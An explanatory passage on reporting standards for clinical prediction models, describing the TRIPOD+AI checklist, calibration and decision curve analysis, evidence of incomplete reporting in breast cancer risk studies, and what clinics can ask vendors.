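The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. It says calibration is best assessed by plotting the model's estimates against observed outcomes with a smoothed curve, which avoids the problems of grouping predictions into bins. It defines model evaluation as covering discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Clinical utility can be assessed, for example, with decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefits of acting on a prediction against the harms at different thresholds. The test data should come from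 different patients than the training data and represent the people the model will serve.

Studies have often failed to meet such reporting standards. *A Systematic Review and Critical Assessment of Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Tools* found that only 4 of 37 studies reported every item listed as essential in the original TRIPOD checklist, and that researchers assessed calibration less often than discrimination.

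A reporting guideline makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, but a fully reported model can still be badly calibrated. TRIPOD+AI covers the model's performance, not the doctor's. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a paper on ear infections, recommends that early evaluations record how clinicians respond to the AI and which errors it introduces. A clinic choosing a model should therefore ask the vendor for a calibration curve from patients like its own and a comparison of doctors' decisions with and without the uncertainty display.
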